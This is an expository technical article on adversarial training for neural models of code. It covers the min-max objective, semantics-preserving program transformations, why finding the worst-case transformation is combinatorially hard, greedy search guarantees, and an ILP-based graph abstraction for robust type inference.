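# Finding the worst-case program transformation when training robust models of code

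## Adversarial training and the models of code it was applied to

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network reliable on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead it. In place of each training example, the network trains on the altered version where its error is greatest. Early work on the method focused on image classifiers, where changes too slight for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In 2020, researchers began to use it on code models, which are neural networks that predict properties of an input program, such as a function's name or a variable's type.

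Models of code have the same weakness. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a network called code2seq correctly predicts a Java method's name, `indexOfTarget`, from its body. Adding a few logging statements changes the prediction to `search`, although the method still does the same job. Such errors are a nuisance in a tool that helps programmers find their way around unfamiliar code, but they are worse in a malware detector, because an attacker can keep rewriting a malicious program, without breaking it, until the detector classifies it as harmless.

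### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that the work on code later took over:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct answer, and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The loss $L$ rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct answer. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the attacker may make, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data.

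The inner maximisation in the formula holds the network fixed and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, which is the problem an attacker faces. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to reduce that highest loss, which is ordinary training on altered data. In practice, training alternates between the two steps, attacking a batch of examples and then updating the network on the results before taking the next batch.

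The formula is appealing because a low value guarantees that no allowed change can do much harm, since the loss is small even at its maximum over $\mathcal{S}$. But the guarantee holds only if the maximiser (any algorithm for the inner problem) really finds that maximum. A maximiser that misses it will make a fragile network look robust.

### How the search works on images

For images the search is fairly easy. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel move up or down by at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, and they solve the inner problem by projected gradient ascent:

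$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The search starts from a random point within the limit $\varepsilon$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, and every pixel moves by a step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has gone past $\varepsilon$, and the cycle repeats. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, the search took 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3. On CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs with pixel values up to 255, it took 7 steps of 2 with a limit of 8.

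In 2017, networks trained this way correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% of digits altered by the strongest attack in the test. For the photographs, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The evidence about the search itself matters more for code. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concede that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist, but gradient methods seem unlikely to find it.

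All this depends on pixel values being continuous, so that a small step along the gradient produces another image. It also depends on each pixel being able to change independently of the others, which makes the projection trivial.

### From a program to numbers

Programs are different, and a very small one is enough to show how. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, use this function:

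```
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

The example function has five sites, or places where a transformation can apply. Two are the variables `b` and `r`, which can be renamed. The other three are positions where a print statement can be inserted: before the first line of the body, between the two lines, and after the second. Each site is filled from a vocabulary of ten tokens: `q`, `i`, `j`, `a`, `b`, `c`, `get`, `set`, `hello` and `world`. In the paper's illustration, renaming `b` to `world` and adding `print("set")` at the end changes the predicted function name from `foo` to `delete`.

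The network takes the function as a sequence of tokens, which are the names, numbers, operators and keywords in the text. Srikant and colleagues count twelve positions, with `b` at 3 and 9. The total is twelve if one leaves out the brackets, the colon and the function's own name (which the network has to predict) and counts each of the three print gaps as a position. Many models split tokens further into subtokens, so `ArrayList` becomes `Array` and `List`.

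Each token then becomes a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. With the ten tokens in the order above, `b` is (0,0,0,0,1,0,0,0,0,0) and `world` has its 1 in the last place. (A working vocabulary also needs entries for `def`, `=` and the rest.) Multiplying this vector by an embedding matrix, which holds one learned row of numbers per token, picks out the token's row. Most software skips the multiplication and looks the row up. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do the multiplication so that they can take the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector. They use that gradient to guide their choice of replacement tokens.

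The simplest network in the 2020 and 2021 experiments is the BiLSTM, a bidirectional long short-term memory network. It processes the sequence of embeddings in both directions, updating a state vector at each token. For name prediction, a second network, the decoder, then produces the name one subtoken at a time.

The abstract syntax tree (AST) makes explicit the grammar that a flat sequence leaves implicit, with names and constants at the leaves and constructs such as loops and assignments at the inner nodes. The line `r = b + 5` becomes an assignment node with two children, the leaf `r` and an addition node whose leaves are `b` and `5`. *code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) builds its network on paths through this tree. It samples 200 pairs of leaves per method and follows the path between each pair. The path from `r` to `5` goes up to the assignment, down to the addition and down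 again to `5`. A BiLSTM encodes the nodes along the path, a further layer combines the result with the embeddings of the two end leaves, and the decoder weights the path vectors anew for every subtoken. An earlier system, *code2vec* (2018), combined all the paths into one vector.

Paths help when two programs differ only on the surface. Alon and colleagues compare two methods that count the occurrences of a character, one with a `for` loop and one with a `do-while` loop. Their token sequences look quite different, but the methods have paths that differ in only one node. The drawback for robustness is that renaming a variable changes every path that ends at it.

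Graph networks keep the whole tree and add edges to it. In *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) connect each token to the next one, and each use of a variable to the places where the program last read or wrote it. In `foo`, one edge runs from the second `b` back to the first, and another connects `r` to the `b` it is computed from. Each node has a state vector. At each step, a node receives messages computed from its neighbours' states and uses their sum to update its own. Allamanis and colleagues run eight steps, so a node's final state can depend on anything up to eight edges away. Their graphs average 2,228 nodes.

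Large language models have since replaced these networks as the usual tools for working with code, and *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) calls them integral to software development. They are also much larger. The original code2seq had 37 million parameters, while the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) was small by the standards of its year.

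### Two tasks and their scores

Most experiments on worst-case transformations use one of two tasks. One is code summarisation, in which the network predicts a method's name from its body. Method names in open-source Java tend to be short and precise, so they are a reasonable substitute for a description of what the method does.

Predictions are scored by subtoken. Suppose the true name is `setMaxConnectionsPerServer`, which has five subtokens, and the network predicts `setConnections`. Both predicted subtokens are right, so precision is 2/2. They cover two of the five true ones, so recall is 2/5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.57, and papers usually multiply it by 100. On the largest of their Java datasets, with about 16 million examples, Alon and colleagues report an F1 of 59.2 for code2seq, 55.2 for a BiLSTM and 48.1 for a Transformer, the architecture behind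 today's language models. The Transformer's last place is a sign of how old these results are. Without splitting names into subtokens, the BiLSTM scored 45.7, so splitting improved F1 more than switching from the BiLSTM to code2seq did.

Srikant and colleagues also report an attack success rate, which is the percentage of output tokens predicted correctly for the original program that the network gets wrong after the transformation. They attack only functions whose names the network predicted entirely correctly, so their F1 before any attack is 100. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attack every test program, and the same type of network scores 34.3 on their full Python test set, so the two papers' F1 figures are not directly comparable.

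The other task is type inference. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) train networks to predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript programs, using nine labels: string, number, boolean, void, a function returning each of these, and a label for everything else. The network makes predictions at many positions in each program, so 3,000 programs yield about 485,000 samples, and a single edit can disrupt many predictions at once.

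Accuracy here is the share of samples the network labels correctly in unmodified programs. A sample counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly or abstains under every allowed modification, so a network that always abstained would be perfectly robust but useless. Bielik and Vechev cannot try every modification, so they try 1,300 per sample. Any failure they miss counts as a success, which means their figures may overstate robustness but cannot understate it. Even so, an LSTM with ordinary training reached 88.2% accuracy and only 44.9% robustness.

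### What counts as an allowed change

Adversarial changes to images are limited mainly by the rule that they must be too small to notice. Code has no obvious equivalent, because a one-character edit can break a program and a long insertion can leave it working as before. Changes to code are instead usually limited to semantics-preserving transformations, which rewrite a program without changing its behaviour. Renaming `b` to `world` throughout `foo` is an example.

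Researchers apply the definition somewhat loosely. Ramakrishnan and colleagues and Srikant and colleagues both treat inserting a print statement as semantics-preserving, even though it adds output, because the function's own computation stays the same.

Bielik and Vechev only require a transformation to be label-preserving, which means that it leaves the correct answer to the prediction task unchanged. Replacing `b = 0` with `b = 7` changes the program's behaviour, since `r` ends up as 12 instead of 5, but both variables are still numbers and a type predictor should still label them as numbers. Bielik and Vechev describe label-preserving changes as a strict superset of semantics-preserving ones. That seems right for types, though not for every task. Allamanis and colleagues also train networks to predict variable names, and for that task, renaming a variable changes the correct answer even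 though it preserves the program's behaviour.

With a set of transformations in hand, the inner problem for programs becomes

$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} L(w,\, q(x),\, y)$$

where $w$ stands for the network's parameters and $q$ is a sequence of $k$ transformations together with their details, such as the new name or the string to print. This is the version of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Srikant and colleagues use $k$ for the number of sites that may change. Rewrites of this kind are still in use against current models: *SoK* (2025) tests how well large language models translate code between languages after exchanging loops and conditions in the source, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes semantics-preserving rewrites as a potent attack surface.

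### Why half a renaming is not a program

Suppose we try projected gradient ascent on `foo` anyway. The gradient at position 3 shows that the loss would rise if the one-hot vector moved from `b` towards `world`, so we take a small step and get a vector with 0.9 in the entry for `b` and 0.1 in the entry for `world`. The network can still compute a loss, because multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives a blend of two rows. But no source text corresponds to the blend. Projecting back to the nearest real token does not help, because that token is `b`, where the search began.

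Reaching another program requires moving all the way from `b` to `world`. The gradient describes how the loss changes near `b`, so predictions based on it may be wrong over such a large move, even about whether the loss goes up or down. Bielik and Vechev observe that a single discrete change disrupts a network far more than a slight shift in a pixel.

A renaming can also be left half done by changing only some occurrences of the variable. If the new name goes in at position 3 but not at position 9, the result is `world = 0` followed by `r = b + 5`, and Python stops with an error because `b` has no value. The two positions have to change together, whereas pixels in an image can be changed independently. Inserting a print statement is harder still because it adds nodes to the syntax tree, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the space of such edits is not differentiable. A gradient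 can guide the choice of string once the statement is there, but it can't guide the insertion itself. The maximiser therefore has to search over whole programs, whose number multiplies with every site and grows with the vocabulary.

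## Why finding the worst transformation is a combinatorial problem

Finding a program's worst variant means choosing which transformations to apply and in what order, where to apply them, and which tokens to put there. Even a short program can have more variants than a computer could ever test. With five sites and ten candidate tokens for each, there are 100,000 combinations, but fifty tests would be enough if the most damaging token at each site could be found separately. This is not possible with a code model, because the network processes all the changes together and the most damaging token at one site can depend on the tokens at the others.

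### Counting the variants

The function `foo` has five sites. Each can stay as it is or take one of ten tokens, which gives 11^5 = 161,051 combinations, but some of these are duplicates or break a rule. The first variable's own name, `b`, is already one of the ten tokens, so it has ten possible names. The second variable can keep its name, `r`, or take any token the first isn't using, so it also has ten. That gives 100 valid pairs of names. The three gaps for print statements have 11^3 = 1,331 combinations, so `foo` has 133,100 distinct valid variants. The rule against name clashes therefore complicates the search without making it much smaller.

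A small network could evaluate all of these variants fairly quickly, but a realistic vocabulary produces far more of them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use 15,000 input tokens, so the same five sites allow 15,001^5 combinations, or about 7.6 × 10^20. At a million network evaluations per second, trying them all would take 24 million years.

A small budget greatly reduces the number of combinations. Suppose the maximiser may change at most k of the five sites, and let v be the size of the vocabulary. The number of combinations is then the sum of C(5, j) · v^j for j from 0 to k, where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j sites out of five. These are the totals before name clashes are excluded:

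| Sites that may change (k) | 10 tokens | 15,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 75,001 |
| 2 | 1,051 | 2.3 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 11,051 | 3.4 × 10^13 |
| 5 | 161,051 | 7.6 × 10^20 |

With k = 1, an exhaustive search of one program is feasible. Adversarial training, however, must find the worst transformation for every training example, and find it again whenever the network's parameters change. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train on 150,000 programs per dataset. Even if every program were as small as `foo`, trying every change to a single site would take about 11 billion network evaluations per pass over the data.

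These figures leave out the choice of transformation types. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use eight. Three rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. The others add dead code, insert a print statement, wrap the method in a try-catch block, replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison, and unroll one step of a while loop. There are therefore 8^5 = 32,768 possible sequences of five transformation types, not counting the choice of tokens.

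Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that, for code2seq and 20,000 test programs, ten sequences per program took about 10 minutes to apply, 120 minutes to complete with tokens and 60 minutes to evaluate. At that rate, trying all 32,768 sequences would take about 430 days, so they sample ten.

Seven of the eight types also require a token. With 15,000 possible tokens, each step has 7 × 15,000 + 1 = 105,001 options, and a sequence of five steps has about 1.3 × 10^25. This total excludes the choice of site (for example, which variable to rename), which the transformation tool makes at random.

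Bielik and Vechev's inner problem maximises the loss over subsets of a program's valid modifications, and they note that there can be infinitely many of these modifications. For example, one of their rewrites replaces an expression with an array that contains the expression and immediately reads it back, so `0` can become `[0, 4][0]`. The result contains new expressions that can be rewritten in the same way, giving `[[0, 4][0], 4][0]` and so on. Only a limit on the number or size of the edits makes the search finite.

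### Changes that depend on one another

Part of the difficulty comes from the rules of the programming language. Srikant and colleagues describe a choice of sites by marking each of the twelve positions in `foo` as changed or unchanged. This gives 2^12 = 4,096 choices, but only 32 are valid, because six positions hold tokens such as `def` and `+` that have to stay, and the two occurrences of `b` have to change together.

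Names also have to stay distinct. Ramakrishnan and colleagues require a different token for each gap in a transformed program. A new name must also differ from the names the program already uses nearby. If `foo` had a third line that printed `b`, giving both variables the name `world` would make the program print 5 instead of 0. The clash would do no harm in `foo` as written, because nothing reads `b` after the second line.

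The best name for one variable may therefore be unavailable because another variable has it. If this were the only interaction between variables, the problem would still be easy. Each pair of variable and name would have a fixed score, and the task would be to give every variable a different name so that the total score is as high as possible. This is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, and fast algorithms solve it exactly.

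The order of edits matters because one edit can create or remove sites for the next. The dead code in the Java experiments has the form `if (false) { int … = 0; }`, where `…` is a gap for the variable's name. The boolean replacement can't be applied to a method without `true` or `false`, but inserting the dead code adds a `false` that it can replace. The replacement turns that `false` into a comparison of two strings, whose text the maximiser can choose, and so removes the site. Order also determines whether a print statement is inside or outside the try-catch block.

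Many orderings of the same transformations lead to the same program. For example, renaming a parameter and then a field gives the same result as renaming the field first. But which orderings are equivalent depends on the program, so a maximiser cannot ignore order and search only the 792 ways to pick five transformations from eight types with repeats allowed.

The most important interaction happens inside the network, which combines the new name of `b` and the string in a print statement into one prediction, even though no rule of Python connects them. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows how easy the search becomes without this interaction. Its attacks replace words or sentences in a text, and it lists malware detection on pieces of code as another use of the same framework. The paper approximates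 the network's output with a first-order Taylor expansion, which is linear, around the original input. Each possible replacement then has a fixed score that doesn't depend on the others. Finding the maximum only requires choosing the best replacement at each position and keeping the positions with the highest gains, which takes polynomial time.

The approximation is poor because a replacement is a large jump, like the one from `b` to `world`. Lei and colleagues tested it on a convolutional network for detecting fake news, allowing changes to 20% of the words. Attacks using the approximation changed the classifier's answer for 12.8% of the texts. A greedy search that ran the network on actual replacements, one word at a time, changed it for 28.4%.

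### The PSPACE-hardness proof

Complexity theory describes the difficulty more precisely than counting does. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe that it is larger. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

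Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that their inner problem is PSPACE-hard. Their proof starts from a problem about finite automata, which are machines that read a string letter by letter, changing state as they go, and accept the string if they finish in an accepting state. The problem is to decide, given m automata, whether there is a string that all of them accept. Dexter Kozen showed in 1977 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is both in PSPACE and PSPACE-hard.

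The reduction turns the automata into a program with m variables, each assigned the starting state of one automaton. One transformation takes a letter as its parameter and replaces each assigned state with the state its automaton would enter after reading that letter. A second transformation does nothing, so short strings can be padded to the full length. The loss is 1 if all the assigned states are accepting and 0 otherwise. A sequence of transformations spells out a string, and a maximiser that reaches a loss of 1 has found a string that every automaton accepts.

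For example, suppose one automaton accepts strings of odd length and another accepts strings whose length leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The states are the remainders, so the program begins as `v1 = 0` and `v2 = 0`. Each application of the transformation adds one letter, which takes the pair `(v1, v2)` through (1,1), (0,2), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,2). Both automata accept for the first time at the fifth pair, so the loss is 0 for the first four steps and becomes 1 at the fifth.

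The proof also needs a budget that allows enough transformations. If each of the m automata has at most n states, there are at most n^m combinations of states. While reading a shortest string that they all accept, the automata never reach the same combination twice, because the part of the string between the two visits could be cut out. A budget of k = n^m transformations is therefore sufficient, and the maximum loss is 1 exactly when the automata all accept some common string.

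### What the theorem leaves out

The transformation in this proof changes `v1 = 0` to `v1 = 1`, which does not preserve the program's behaviour. The theorem therefore applies to transformations in general and not to the semantics-preserving ones that Ramakrishnan and colleagues use in their experiments. The same argument works for semantics-preserving transformations if the assignments are in a block that never runs and the transformation rewrites only that block.

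The length of the sequence is a more serious limit. Twenty automata with ten states each need a budget of 10^20 transformations, while the attacks in the paper use k = 1 and k = 5. The problem is short to state, because 10^20 takes only 21 digits to write, but the sequence that solves it is too long for anyone to write out. The step beyond NP depends on allowing sequences this long.

Suppose instead that the budget is at most polynomial in the size of the program. Then the problem of deciding whether some sequence of k transformations raises the loss above a given threshold is in NP. The certificate is the sequence, including its sites and tokens. To check it, a computer applies the transformations, runs the network and compares the loss with the threshold.

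This argument holds only if the loss is computable in polynomial time and the program stays reasonably short. Some transformations can make it grow quickly. Unrolling one step of a loop copies its body, so unrolling ten nested loops from the inside outwards doubles the innermost code ten times, to 1,024 copies. A limit on program size prevents this.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues contrast their result with computer vision, where finding adversarial examples is NP-complete. This difference disappears with budgets like those in their experiments.

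*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding classification for text. Finding a set of word substitutions that fools a classifier is in NP. Proving that no such set exists is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Counting the successful sets is harder than either.

This asymmetry matters for adversarial training. If a maximiser returns a damaging program, running the network on that program confirms the damage. If it doesn't, there may be no damaging program, or the search may have missed one. Yang and colleagues add a third possibility, a bug in the verification software.

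They also prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the budget is fixed. With n positions, at most v candidates per position and a budget of r substitutions, trying every combination takes roughly (nv)^r network evaluations. The case r = 1 is the easy one in the first row of the table above.

But the exponent is still r, and v is much larger for code than for text. Lei and colleagues allow at most 15 paraphrases per word, because most words have few close substitutes. A variable can take almost any name without changing what the program does, so v can be 15,000, the size of the whole vocabulary. That is a thousand times as many candidates per position, so five changes require 10^15 times as much work.

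### Renaming alone is enough

Membership in NP gives only an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. A reduction from 3-SAT shows that finding the worst variable renaming is already NP-hard when the budget can grow with the program. The construction below is a new illustration, not a published result, but it uses only textbook steps.

An instance of 3-SAT has p variables that can be true or false, and c clauses, each of which lists three conditions such as "u1 is true, or u2 is false, or u3 is true". The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. For p = 3, the program to attack is

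```
x1 = 0
x2 = 0
x3 = 0
```

and a larger instance simply has more lines. The maximiser may rename each variable `xi` to `Ti`, which stands for true, or to `Fi`, which stands for false. All these names are different, so they cannot clash, and every variant of the program behaves in the same way. There are 2^p ways to choose the names.

The network receives the program as one-hot vectors. Let $a_i$ be the entry for `Ti` at the position of the i-th variable, so that $a_i$ is 1 if the variable has its "true" name and 0 if it has any other. For each clause j, the network adds up the conditions that hold. In the clause above, the sum is

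$$s_j = a_1 + (1 - a_2) + a_3,$$

which is 0 only for the names `F1`, `T2` and `F3`. The sum may be 1, 2 or 3 when the clause holds, and the network has to turn all of these into 1. A single hidden unit does that with the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0:

$$g_j = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_j), \qquad N = \sum_{j=1}^{c} g_j.$$

N is now the number of satisfied clauses. The last layer gives the correct label a constant score of c − 1/2 and a wrong label the score N. The usual cross-entropy loss is then

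$$L = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,N - c + 1/2}\right),$$

which exceeds log 2 exactly when N = c. The network therefore changes its answer only if the new names satisfy every clause. A fast maximiser that always found the worst renaming would also solve 3-SAT quickly, so finding it is NP-hard. The network needs only one hidden unit per clause, and the decision problem is in NP by the argument above, which makes it NP-complete.

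An attacker gains little by satisfying most of the clauses but not all of them. A random choice of names satisfies a clause on three different variables with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 70 of 80 such clauses on average. At N = 70 the loss is below 0.0001 and the prediction is still correct, while at N = 80 the loss is 0.97 and the prediction is wrong.

The network in this argument has hand-made weights, and training may not produce one like it. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst instances. It means that no fast method works for every network and every budget unless P = NP, but an exact solver may still handle a particular small network.

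Trained networks do resemble the construction in one respect: the damaging combinations can be rare. Yang and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model from 2018, by substituting words in film reviews. Their directed search succeeded in more than 89.7% of cases and changed 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90.66% of the regions they tested around the reviews, BERT withstood a random set of substitutions with a probability above 0.9, so a random search would usually miss the damaging combinations.

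### When greedy search has a guarantee

A natural shortcut is to build the set of changes one site at a time, always adding the site that helps the attacker most. Lei and colleagues asked when this greedy search is provably good. They define f(S) as the highest score the attacker's chosen wrong answer can get when only the sites in S may be changed. Adding a site to S never lowers f, because the attacker can leave that site unchanged.

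The guarantee requires f to be submodular, which means that returns diminish. If A is a subset of B, and s is a site outside B, then

$$f(A \cup \{s\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{s\}) - f(B).$$

In other words, adding a site to a small set of changes increases the score by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, for functions with this property, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain over the starting score.

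Suppose the best set has k sites. Adding all of them to the current set would close the remaining gap to the best score. With diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/k of that gap, and greedy search picks a site that does no worse. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. For five sites, greedy search is guaranteed to close at least 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, of the original gap.

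Lei and colleagues say f is submodular for two kinds of network. The first is a convolutional text classifier without the usual dropout and softmax layers. Its filters must read non-overlapping windows of words, its output weights must be non-negative, and no permitted replacement may lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, which excludes ReLU.

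Even the networks in use at the time were far from meeting these conditions. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attack and the BiLSTM of Ramakrishnan and colleagues each have 512 hidden units.

The first of the two results also fails when a site has more than one candidate token, as a small counterexample that is not in the paper shows. Suppose a network has three filters, which respond to names about reading, writing and deleting and have output weights of 2, 2 and 3. Variable A can become `read`, and variable B can become `write`. Variable C can become either `readWrite`, which activates the first two filters, or `delete`, which activates the third. None of the original names activates a filter, and all of the conditions hold.

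C alone has a value of 4, with the name `readWrite`. A and C together have a value of 5, because the best name for C becomes `delete` once A supplies `read`. B and C together also have a value of 5, and all three variables have a value of 7. Adding A to C therefore gains 1, but adding A to B and C gains 2. Because the gain is greater for the larger set, f is not submodular. The printed proof doesn't account for this because it compares sets of changes that use the same tokens on their shared sites, whereas the best token for C changes when other sites are added.

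The example also shows why even greedy search is hard to run. Computing f(S) exactly requires searching again over the tokens at every site in S whenever a site is added. For `foo` with 15,000 tokens, the first step takes 75,000 network evaluations and the second takes 900 million, because there are 15,000² pairs of tokens to try for each of the four remaining sites.

Practical greedy attacks avoid this by keeping the tokens they have already chosen. In the example, such an attack first picks `readWrite`, which has the largest initial gain, 4. Neither `read` nor `write` then adds anything, so the attack stops at 4 out of 7, or 57% of the optimum. This is below the 63% that the theorem would guarantee.

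The attack that Lei and colleagues recommend partly accounts for such interactions. It uses gradients to pick up to five words, then looks for the best combination of replacements for all of them at once. On the fake-news classifier, again with 20% of the words open to change, it succeeded 45.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% for greedy search that replaces one word at a time. Interactions may not explain the whole difference. The classifier ran with some random dropout during the attack, and Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise can hide the effect of a single replacement more easily than the effect of five.

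Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, treat an attack as choosing a set of substitutes, with at most one for each word. They write that evolutionary algorithms, which vary a population of candidate attacks, generally do better on text than simple heuristics such as greedy substitution, and they attribute this to the wider search. We would expect this result if substitutes interact, but it does not directly test submodularity.

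A further obstacle for code is that the definition of f assumes a fixed list of sites. Renaming variables fits this assumption, as does swapping words in a text, but inserting dead code does not, because it creates sites that aren't on the list when the search begins. The main benefit of an insertion may be that it makes a later edit possible, and a greedy search doesn't count that benefit because it scores each step by its immediate effect on the loss.

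## Shrinking the search with an integer linear program

The search for a damaging transformation gets smaller if fewer parts of the program can affect the prediction. Bielik and Vechev use this idea to make type inference more robust. They train a graph network, use an integer linear program (ILP) to find which connections in the program graph the network doesn't need, and delete them before training it further. An ILP is an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and whole-number variables.

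The ILP selects which kinds of connection to keep in the program's graph, without considering any transformations. A separate, much cruder step looks for damaging transformations by trying random edits. In the min-max formula, as Bielik (2020) explains in *Robust Models for Source Code*, the inner maximisation normally ranges over S(x), the valid transformations of a program x. After the other connections are deleted, it ranges over S(α(x)), where the abstraction α reduces the graph to the connections judged relevant. Bielik adds that the reduction works with all types of transformation and could be combined with gradient-guided search.

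### What the abstraction removes

The paper's running example is a short JavaScript function:

```
(hex, radix) => {
    v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
    red = v >> 16;
}
```

The call to `parseInt` returns a number whatever the parameters are called. But a network that reads the whole function can be influenced by the name `hex`. In Bielik and Vechev's illustration, renaming `hex` to `color` makes the network predict that the parameter is a number and that `substring` returns a boolean. It still gives the right type for `parseInt`, but its confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

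The function's name and the fact that it takes two arguments are enough to predict the type of `parseInt`. An abstraction that keeps only this information reduces the statement to `parseInt(_, _)`, so the name of the first parameter can no longer affect the prediction.

The program graph starts from the abstract syntax tree. Each node has a type, such as "identifier" or "binary expression", and a value, such as `b` or `+`. The graph adds edges between uses of the same variable and from each return statement to its function. Each connection starts as two directed edges, so that messages can travel both ways, and the abstraction may keep only one of them.

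The method keeps or drops all edges with the same edge feature together. An edge feature consists of the type of the edge and the types of the nodes at its two ends. In `r = b + 5`, the edge from `b` to the addition has the feature (tree edge, identifier, binary expression). If the abstraction drops this feature, it removes the edge from every variable to any binary expression that has it as a direct operand, in every program.

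The rule uses only an edge's feature because, if the decision to keep an edge depended on the whole program, an attacker could change it by editing a distant line, and the prediction would again depend on the whole program. Edge features contain no names or constants, so renaming a variable or replacing a number never changes which edges remain. A structural edit still can. For example, wrapping `x` in a conditional expression that returns `x` either way gives the node a new parent of a different type, and so an edge with a different feature. The method therefore applies the abstraction to the transformed program, not the original.

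If a maximiser misses a damaging renaming, the network stays vulnerable to it. An abstraction that wrongly cuts off a useful node makes the network less accurate, but renaming that node can no longer mislead the network, because it never receives the node's messages.

### From gradients to flows

The method first estimates how much each node matters to a prediction. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's embedding, adds up the absolute values of the entries, and divides by the total for all nodes:

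$$a_v = \frac{\lVert \nabla_v L \rVert_1}{\sum_{u} \lVert \nabla_u L \rVert_1}$$

The result is the node's attribution, and the attributions in a graph sum to 1. If the sums of absolute values are 0.6 for one node, 1.4 for another and 0 for the rest, the two nodes have attributions of 0.3 and 0.7.

The next step is to keep the relevant nodes connected to the node whose type the network has to predict. Bielik and Vechev express this as a flow problem, with the node to be predicted as the sink. Every other node with an attribution above a threshold is a source that sends out flow equal to its attribution times 100, rounded down to a whole number. The sink absorbs all of this flow. In symbols, $r_v$ is the amount node v sends out, which is negative for the sink and zero for nodes that are neither source nor sink.

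The flow along an edge from s to t is $f_{st}$. It may not exceed the capacity $cost_q$ of the edge's feature q, and all edges with the same feature have the same capacity. The ILP is

$$\min \sum_{q} cost_q$$

subject to

$$0 \le f_{st} \le cost_{\phi(s,t)} \quad \text{for every edge,}$$

$$r_v + \sum_{s} f_{sv} = \sum_{t} f_{vt} \quad \text{for every node,}$$

where $\phi(s,t)$ is the feature of the edge. The last constraint is flow conservation: whatever a node sends out and receives must equal what leaves it. Every sample in the dataset contributes its own flows and constraints, but the capacities are common to all of them, so a single ILP covers the whole dataset. The method then deletes every edge whose feature has a capacity of zero.

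### The six-node example

The paper illustrates the encoding with a tree of six nodes, whose types are A, B, C and D:

```
1 (A)
├── 2 (A)
│   ├── 4 (C)
│   └── 5 (B)
└── 3 (B)
    └── 6 (D)
```

The network makes a prediction for node 1. Node 6 has an attribution of 0.7 and node 1 has the remaining 0.3. The method ignores node 1's attribution, because node 1 is the sink and needs no path to itself. That leaves node 6 as the only source, with $r_6 = 70$, and node 1 as the sink, with $r_1 = -70$.

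A tree has only one route between two nodes, so the flow must go from 6 to 3 and then to 1. The five connections make ten directed edges with seven different features:

| Feature | Edges | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| q1 (A to A) | 1→2, 2→1 | 0 |
| q2 (A to B) | 1→3, 2→5 | 0 |
| q3 (B to A) | 3→1, 5→2 | 70 |
| q7 (D to B) | 6→3 | 70 |
| the other three | 2→4, 4→2, 3→6 | 0 |

The abstraction keeps q3 and q7 and deletes the rest. It also keeps the edge from 5 to 2, which carries no flow, because that edge has the same feature as the one from 3 to 1. The extra edge is harmless here because the edge from 2 to 1 is gone, so messages from node 5 reach node 2 but can't go any further.

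The prediction now depends only on nodes 1, 3 and 6. If each of the six nodes could keep its value or take one of ten others, the original graph would have 11^6 = 1,771,561 variants. Those variants contain only 11^3 = 1,331 different combinations of values for the three nodes that affect the prediction.

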